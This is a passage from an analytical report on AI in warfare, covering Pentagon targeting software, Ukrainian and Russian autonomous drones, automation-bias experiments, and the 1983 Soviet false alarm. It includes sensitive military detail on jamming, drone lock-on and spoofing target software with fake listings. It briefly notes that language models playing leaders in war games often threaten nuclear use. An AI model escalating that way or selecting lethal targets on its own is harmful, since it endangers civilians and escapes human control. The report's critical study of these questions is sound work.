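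Staff may also stop looking for mistakes themselves, as some reportedly did when they expected Maven to find old data. The software will probably do worst on places with little public information, such as a rural clinic without a website. An enemy could also exploit it by creating a fake online listing for a school inside a real base, so analysts cannot delete every target the software flags. More alerts will not help if commanders can bypass them. Requiring a named person to answer the warnings about a target in writing before it goes forward would make bypassing them harder, although it would slow the campaign.

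The new checks also do not correct the original error. Maven can flag a school but cannot change the military's authoritative databases, so someone still has to update the entry. Otherwise, the next planner who looks up the building will see the old label.

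## Ukraine: drones that finish an attack without a pilot

A Ukrainian drone pilot usually sees the target on live video, which is much better evidence than the old file used by the officers who approved the Minab strike. But jamming often cuts off the video in the last few hundred metres. Ukraine and Russia have both fitted drones with terminal guidance, software that can complete the attack after the pilot loses contact. A person still picks the target in most of these attacks, but in 2026 there were reports of drones that picked their own.

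### Why jamming moves decisions onto the drone

The typical attack drone at the front is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive and a camera. The pilot steers by video that the drone sends over a radio link, which a jammer can block with noise. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), which draws on interviews with dozens of officials, soldiers and manufacturers, describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A pilot can therefore fly for kilometres with a clear picture and lose it just before impact.

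Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers interfere with Ukraine's own drones. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck going 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

Onboard software can steer a drone without a link to the pilot. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the software may have to steer alone only briefly, when the pilot could not have steered anyway. But the attack now goes ahead after the link is lost, whereas previously the drone would probably have missed.

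A drone can also resist jamming without autonomy by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so the pilot stays in control until impact. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. The cable limits the range, so it doesn't suit Ukrainian drones that attack targets deep inside Russia. These drones must first cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide. They can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

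### From lock-on to impact

VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems, according to manufacturers who spoke to CSIS. The pilot enters a PIN and then flies the drone towards the target area. The PIN prevents an enemy who captures the drone from using its targeting function. The screen shows how bad the interference is. If it becomes severe, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.

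The pilot then searches the video for a target and activates the lock, after which the software steers. The pilot can still make small corrections while the link holds, for example towards the thinner armour of a tank. If the link drops, the drone continues to the selected point on its own.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module for about $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline.

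The target lock can also fail. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. If it had swerved towards a passing ambulance, a pilot without a link to the drone could not have intervened.

These drones are semi-autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definitions, and they are the best documented in combat. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026. The ministry did not give the starting number.

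The Hornet, an American-developed drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, is harder to classify. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months, most with AI guidance. Janes describes a system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, while RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, writes that drones of this type home in "semi-autonomously". Whether a Hornet counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether a person or the drone picks the target vehicle on a given flight, which cannot be determined from the number of launches.

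Ukraine also uses terminal guidance against incoming attack drones. Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* reports on a system that passed combat testing in the Kharkiv region. An operator selects a target and authorises the attack, and the interceptor then completes it without a pilot. The 95 per cent is the minister's estimate of how much of the process is automatic, not the interceptor's hit rate.

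### How many drones it takes to get a hit

Terminal guidance appears to raise hit rates considerably, but the usual figures are estimates. CSIS took its hit rates for manually flown drones from interviews with operators. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters a higher rate for such drones in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Dividing 100 by the percentage hit rate gives the average number of drones needed per hit, assuming that every drone has the same chance of hitting.

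| Type of attack | Estimated hit rate | Drones per hit | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, most FPV missions | 10–15% | 7–10 | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Manual, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Manual, in 2024 | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | Official cited by GZERO Media |
| With autonomous guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | CSIS |

At a 15 per cent hit rate, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs about 1.3. The gap is wider if a commander wants to be 90 per cent sure of a hit, which takes 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher. CSIS elsewhere puts the improvement at three to four times, although a rise from 15 to 75 per cent would be fivefold. For a skilled pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time, reaching 75 per cent would less than double the rate.

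The percentages depend on which drones are counted. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses half of them before the pilot can lock on to a target, and hits with 75 per cent of the rest, it gets 37 or 38 hits, or about one for every 2.7 drones launched. Counting only the drones that locked on would make the system look twice as good. "Hit" is also a loose term. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

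The best public test took place in September 2026. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six passed by hitting it at least twice. A system that hits 75 per cent of the time would pass about 84 per cent of the time, so the result fits the CSIS estimate, but it would also fit a hit rate of 60 per cent. The ministry did not publish the individual hit rates or mention any jamming. Still, the test suggests that AI targeting has improved since a pilot told Euromaidan Press it was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground.

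### Delta, the command system above the drones

A pilot often learns where to look from Delta, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map. Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteer technologists, created an early version in 2015, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* contrasts Delta, which grew from a single useful application, with the Pentagon's decades of trying to connect the data of all its services from the top down.

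Much of what Delta automates is searching and paperwork. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* describes a module, Vezha, that streams video from many drones to command posts, and software called Avengers that scans the feeds in the background. Another program, Griselda, transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, picks out places and events, and puts them on the map. Its founder told CSIS that it cuts the human labour by 99 per cent. Crews enter their drone type, launch point, route and mission into a planning module, Mission Control, which produces their reports automatically, according to UNN's *Mission Control for drone management in DELTA is being launched*.

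The government says Avengers finds 70 per cent of enemy equipment, in 2.2 seconds on average. Detection at night was still in development when UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network Ukraine’s DELTA Fully Deployed* reported this. At that rate, the software misses three visible vehicles in ten. The figure does not measure how often the software marks a tractor as a tank, the error that endangers civilians.

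People still do much of this work by hand. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI war room just got real* (2025) reports that operators watch live video and mark Russian positions, and that units assign strikes on the map with a module called Target Hub. An officer can click on a howitzer to see when someone first spotted it and which units have already attacked it. In *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a battalion chief of staff recalls that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery fire. With Delta, it takes three to five minutes.

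An artillery crew that fires three minutes after a report has to trust the mark on the map. An FPV pilot sent to the same mark can check the target through the drone's camera and turn away if the reported launcher is actually a water tanker. Drone crews check Griselda's leads in the same way. With terminal guidance, the pilot can still make this independent check until the drone locks on, but the check is lost if the drone finds its own target.

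### Drones that choose a target within an area

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall and exploded on its way to a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian commanders and forensic investigators concluded that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that near it the drone selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

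Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together without sending radio signals. They carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. This evidence shows that nobody was steering the drones, but it would also fit drones that simply flew to stored coordinates.

The evidence that the drone chose a target is in its software. The investigators said the software was unencrypted, so they could read which objects its developers had trained it to attack. Their account comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the computer model.

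If the investigators are right, the Russian operators chose to attack a petrol station, and the drone then selected a propane tank there as its target. The operators' decision put civilians in danger, and better image recognition would only have made the drone more likely to hit the tank. A pilot with a working link could have seen people running and turned the drone away, but might not have.

Ukraine has also tried such weapons, though there is less public evidence of it. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front and switched on a "Terminator" mode that was meant to attack any target in a given area. Piloted drones later found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers there. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) summarises his account.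 It depends on his word and on the inference that the quadcopters killed the soldiers, who could have died from something else in front-line fighting.

Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that Ukraine tested another drone in strikes on occupied Crimea. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* reports that the drone chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot, and that Ukraine has not mass-produced it. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those strikes.

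Soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have also described using the Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company, Swift Beat. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the drone's software can pick out a specific target, lock on and complete the attack, with or without a pilot. This description of its capabilities does not establish that the drone has killed anyone it selected itself.

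Some experts told Kramer that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because nothing checks what an ordinary shell is about to hit. They are right about shells, but a camera makes a weapon safer only if the software also recognises what it must not hit, and the investigators in Zaporizhzhia described a program trained to find propane tanks.

### Swarms

CSIS defines a swarm as a group of drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together, and in early 2025 it found only small experiments with them. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. The six drones that flew as a group over Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so they were probably not coordinating.

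The first reports of a swarm in combat came in September 2025. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) described a group of three Ukrainian drones that decided among themselves how and when to attack. Even if the report is accurate, dividing a task among three drones is far simpler than directing hundreds.

Bondar warns in *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms* that Russia is well on its way to having swarms. Ukrainian military sources said in December 2024 that Russia had begun fitting AI to its Shahed-136 long-range attack drones. Better navigation or target recognition on each drone would not by itself make them a swarm, because they would also have to coordinate. Coordination brings back the problem of jamming, since the enemy can jam the radio messages that drones exchange.

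### Why a person still picks most targets

Both armies use inflatable tanks, fake artillery and camouflage, which confuse recognition software as well as people. Fog, darkness and crowded streets make recognition even harder. CSIS lists these among the main obstacles to automatic target recognition, though it also says AI spots some decoys that fool the human eye. Developers keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its disguises. A person can use context that the model may lack, such as the fact that a tank has not moved for a week and has no tracks leading to it.

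A drone attacking without a pilot may also be unable to tell whose soldiers it has found. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, but the category "infantry" does not distinguish Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones, and the two armies drive many of the same vehicles. InternetUA gives friendly fire and attacks on civilians as reasons why Aero Center's test may have remained a one-off. A drone that attacks any infantry it finds would also have to recognise when soldiers are surrendering, because the law protects those who do. The CSIS study opens with a Russian prisoner who saw only drones until he gave himself up.

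A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions. The defence ministry also says that a human decides on each strike. But most of the technical objections weaken as the software improves, and some developers already plan more autonomy. ZIR's maker is working on a system that finds and attacks targets by itself. The Fourth Law wants pilots only to launch a drone and mark a point on the map. The drone would then fly there, drop its bomb and return in radio silence.

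The war also gives Ukraine reasons to automate. Russia has far more soldiers, and drone pilots have become prime targets. Fedorov wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. In air defence, Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* points out that an operator can deal with only a limited number of incoming drones a minute. An army also saves money when it needs two drones per target instead of nine.

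The pilot can end up with less of a choice even if the rule never changes. Recognition software used to work from about 300 metres, but CSIS estimates that by early 2025 its range in combat averaged one kilometre. Locking on from farther away keeps the drone clear of short-range jammers, but the target is then only a few pixels on the pilot's screen. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes an enthusiastic user who says you might not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a box around it. A pilot who locks on to that box has formally selected a target, but has no evidence of what it is except the software's label.

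Less experienced pilots may find the box especially hard to question. CSIS reports that soldiers can now learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That greatly helps an army short of people, but learning to activate a lock is much easier than learning to tell a decoy from a tank on a poor video feed.

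## Experiments on how people weigh a machine's advice about targets

A drone pilot who locks on to a distant box drawn by software is taking advice without being able to check it. This may be sensible if the software is usually right and the pilot would otherwise be guessing. Researchers use the term automation bias only when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An officer with this bias may approve a strike on a clinic because the software labels it a barracks. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. It may lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning that the building is a clinic.

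Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike reportedly made an error of omission when they expected Maven to flag old files. Errors of commission are easier to study, because a researcher can give people wrong advice and count how many follow it.

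### A survey of 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, but told participants that it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They described this source as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing.

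The researchers compared how often people switched after AI advice with their score on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. People with the lowest scores switched 20 per cent of the time, those with middling scores 25 per cent, and those with the highest scores 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, beginners trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

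The evidence for this is suggestive at best. About half the advice was correct, so many of the people who switched were using it well. Few participants scored near the top of the index, which runs from 0 to 1. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Less skilled participants also switched more often. Those who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. This is reasonable if they knew they were bad at the task.

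### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, did the same task (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). The researchers had emailed 529 students on a compulsory course and offered a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

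The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. They counted how often participants switched their answers to match wrong advice from the AI.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Score for AI knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
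| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer after correct advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are more useful because they cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, when this mistake was possible. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 12 per cent.

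Cadets also paid more attention than the public to the description of the adviser. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The public's practice score is a bigger problem, because they got 52 per cent right when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to follow an AI that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so some of what the paper counts as bias may have been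 sensible. Adjusting for practice scores only partly solves this. The adjusted analysis also found no sign that people with more AI background made fewer of these errors, although it tested for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one.

The paper's figure for algorithm aversion, about 45 per cent in both groups, is harder to interpret. It appears to count every round in which the AI was right and the person kept their answer. Only about half the advice was right, so 45 per cent of all rounds is roughly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. In many of those, the person must have been right already and the AI agreed. The cadets were probably right first time more often, so the two groups could have differed in how readily they accepted good corrections even though their totals were similar.

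### When people cannot check, or stop checking

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a simulated drone-strike task. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After a robot gave its answer, participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

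The robot's advice was random. When it contradicted people's answers, they reversed them 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 per cent in the second (423 participants). Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent and from 65 to 41 per cent respectively. A robot that looked and talked like a person had only slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

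The most likely reason for the gap between these results and the cadets' is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. But people can follow wrong advice even when they can look at the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced, although the task was familiar and they had the image in front of them.

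### How well a survey predicts behaviour in combat

A 12-minute survey differs from targeting work in ways that probably make automation bias look rarer than it is. The aircraft advice was wrong half the time, but an army would not keep software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven typically starts with an object the software has already marked.

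The effect of danger is harder to predict. Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task was not particularly stressful and does not resemble real military procedures. In combat, Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification, while the crew of the Vincennes disregarded correct data. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, but they wrongly say that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

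Surveys also leave out the organisation the reviewer works in. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged criminal cases with help from a fictitious AI, and only 17 per cent accepted its assessment when it was wrong. Yet officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a real tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. The tool may be right about most low-risk prisoners, so this does not prove bias. But only about 18 per cent of those it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, which ought to produce more disagreement. An official who wants to change a rating needs a second person to validate the change, whereas a survey respondent can disagree with one click.

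Military reviewers can face stronger pressure to agree, such as the 20 seconds per name that one officer reported in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures call for more trust in software than it deserves, the results can be bad even if no individual is biased. The cadet experiment is good evidence that some future officers can resist wrong advice when they can check it, but it provides little evidence about whether their commanders will give them the means to do so.

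### What a reviewer who defers is worth

Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who checks every target independently and catches 80 per cent of the errors leaves 20 wrong targets. If the same reviewer defers to the machine nine times in ten, only 10 of the errors fall among the 100 targets that are checked. The reviewer catches eight of those, and 92 wrong targets remain.

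This leaves out the correct advice that a reviewer rejects. The table assumes that the reviewer rejects 10 per cent of the correct targets they check.

| What the reviewer does | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Checks all 1,000 | 20 | 90 |
| Checks 100 at random | 92 | 9 |
| Checks the 100 most doubtful, which contain half the errors | 60 | 5 |

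The reviewer who checks everything makes 110 mistakes, more than the machine makes alone. Similarly, in the forecasting experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them more willing to use it and more confident, but less accurate. In targeting, the two kinds of mistake harm different people. Checking everything prevents 80 strikes on the wrong people but also spares 90 real targets. Most people would accept that trade if the targets were junior militants asleep at home, but if they were missiles about to launch, sparing the 90 could lead to more deaths than the 80 strikes would have caused.

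The 80 per cent figure also depends on people having evidence independent of the machine, which the officers with the outdated database in the earlier example lacked.

### Arkin's case for delegating

If human reviewers add so little, it may be better to improve the machine and remove the person. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known humanitarian argument for this in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and because it does not need to protect itself, it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors than a soldier, combine information faster, and avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes. It could also report abuses by the soldiers it works with. Arkin does not expect such a machine to be perfect, but argues that it would save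 civilian lives if it broke the law of war less often than soldiers do.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of troops who had served in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted mistreating noncombatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically. This supports Arkin's view that emotion leads to abuse, but the survey did not measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which is the rate a machine would have to improve on.

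Arkin is also more cautious than some of his critics suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he wrote that machines could eventually outperform soldiers, "but not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium until they met international standards. In a later article, he recommended such machines only for narrow missions, such as countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and for intense wars between states.

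Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software module that would hold the law of war and the rules of engagement and block attacks that broke them. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the most practical objection, asking how the module would classify people correctly in a war where fighters wear no uniforms. If it labelled a civilian as a fighter, its rule against shooting civilians would not protect that person. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2010, but whether a man is a fighter often depends on facts that a camera cannot capture.

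Calm machines would also carry out bad policies. Arkin lists pressure for a high body count among the causes of war crimes. Software is not subject to that pressure, but it will list more targets when someone lowers the threshold for inclusion, as Israeli officers said they did with Lavender. A soldier can refuse an order, but Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots the right to do so.

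Ramos (2026) replies from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have prevented this, but he still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story fits Arkin's argument better than he acknowledges, since an exhausted man with excellent support decided wrongly. But all his sources agreed, and a machine relying on the same reports could have made the same mistake.

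Other critics would object even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that software can correctly identify someone as a lawful target and still miss a reason to spare them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect* (2016), grants that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted, but argues that such targeting fails to show proper respect for the people targeted. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* sets a standard that a machine could in principle meet, which is to behave as a responsible combatant would, including by minimising harm to civilians. Whether a machine meets that standard depends on how it performs, which is Arkin's question. No error rate would settle Sparrow's objection,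 though the error rate probably matters more to families living under these weapons.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The cadet study seems to support training as a remedy, but it did not randomly assign people to be cadets. Among the radiologists, experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced were still wrong more than half the time. Wood and Rebera want armed forces to train practical judgement and to treat it as a finite resource. In practice this might mean limiting how many difficult approvals one officer handles in a shift, which is sensible but still needs to be tested.

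Telling people how often the machine is wrong has had mixed results. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people at a Canadian university to find mines in sonar images with software that was right 83 per cent of the time. In one session the software raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the images without mines. In another it did so on 24 per cent but missed fewer mines. The half who were told these rates trusted the software more and applied a steadier standard, but were no better at finding mines than the rest. Participants were right 81 or 82 per cent of the time with the software and 84 per cent without it, once they had practised.

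Those participants knew only the average rate. Showing the software's uncertainty about each image might work better, because a reviewer could concentrate on the most doubtful cases, as in the last row of the table above. This helps only if the software is least certain where it is most often wrong. Software that relied on the outdated file on the Minab school would have shown no uncertainty about that target.

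Explaining a machine's advice does not reliably stop people from relying on it too much. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the machine's answer took less effort than working it out alone.

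A third approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, meaning a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the versions that reduce overreliance most also tend to frustrate users. According to *AI Watchdog*, three such functions failed to reduce bias when 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

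In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, when the AI was mistaken, 66 per cent of the people who judged the case before seeing its assessment got it right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the assessment first. When the first group then saw the assessment and could revise their verdict, their accuracy dropped to 43 per cent. The other group scored 34 per cent at the same step, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. A second experiment with 260 people also found no lasting benefit from judging first.

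The researchers therefore suggest that a person should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement. For targeting, this would mean recording the officer's first judgement before the software showed its answer, so that any later change would be visible. In the worked example, a reviewer who judged all 1,000 targets independently would disagree with the machine 170 times, correctly in 80 cases and mistakenly in 90. A third person would need 34 hours to settle these disagreements at 12 minutes each.

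## Escalation: the 1983 false alarm and war games played by language models

When a person and a machine disagree, asking a third person to decide takes time, and in a nuclear crisis there may be only minutes. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer wrongly reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles, and the officer on duty had to decide whether to believe it. A mistaken response could have started a war. Researchers now study the danger of escalation partly by having language models play national leaders in war games, where the models often threaten or use nuclear weapons. How often they do so depends heavily on the rules and wording of the game.

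### The false alarm of September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow that received data from Oko, a network of early-warning satellites. The satellites were designed to detect the infrared light of missile exhausts. Soon after midnight the system reported one launch from the United States, followed by four more. Missiles launched from the United States take about half an hour to reach Russia, and Soviet leaders would have needed much of that time to choose a response and send the orders. Relations were already very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard.

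Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would begin a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Radars cannot see over the horizon, so the lack of confirmation proved little in the first minutes, but none came later either. Investigators eventually concluded that sunlight on high clouds had lined up with the satellites' orbits and looked like missile exhaust.

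Petrov later said he had thought the alarm about as likely to be real as false, but there was a good general reason to doubt it. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives one false alarm every ten years, while the chance of a real attack is 1 per cent a year. Over a thousand years it would give about ten real alarms and 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. The risk of war was probably higher than usual that autumn, but a report of only five missiles made a real attack less likely.

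Petrov had no power to launch anything, so historians tend to be more cautious than popular accounts, which often say that he saved the world. A warning from him would have gone to senior officers and then to the political leadership, and they would have looked for confirmation from the radars. Nobody knows what they would have done with a few minutes left and a duty officer telling them that the attack was real. Petrov probably spared them that decision, which was important, though less than preventing a war.

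Petrov had a little time, evidence that did not come from the satellites, and the authority to call the alarm false. But much depended on who was on duty. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he thought colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on.

### Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation

The Soviet Union built another system, Perimeter, in case a real attack killed its leaders before they could order retaliation. It entered service in the mid-1980s, and Western writers often call it Dead Hand. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and designers, who describe these steps:

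1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff. If it can, it does not go further.
4. If it can't, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If those officers decide to launch, command rockets take off and transmit orders by radio to the surviving nuclear missiles.

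People switch the system on, and officers make the final decision to launch. Designers considered a version without the officers, but by most accounts the leadership rejected it. It is less clear how freely the officers could refuse to launch.

Perimeter may have made an accidental war less likely. A leader who received an alarm like the one in 1983 could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack turned out to be real. Without it, the same leader might have felt forced to launch before the missiles landed. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could do little to deter an American attack. The officers in the bunker would also have had to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack knowing little more than what the sensors reported and that nobody was answering.

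### How automated forces could escalate by accident

Petrov's decision to doubt the warning slowed things down. Conventional forces that respond automatically might not leave anyone time to do the same. In this hypothetical example, two rival navies patrol a strait with ships, drones and unmanned boats:

- At 0 seconds, a drone from country A loses its satellite signal and drifts towards a ship from country B.
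- At 5 seconds, B's ship jams the drone automatically.
- At 10 seconds, A's software treats the jamming as preparation for an attack and has its unmanned boats aim their weapons radars at the ship.
- At 15 seconds, the ship's defensive system detects the radars and sinks the nearest boat.
- At 40 seconds, a missile battery on A's coast, which has standing permission to return fire, launches at the ship, which has 200 sailors aboard.

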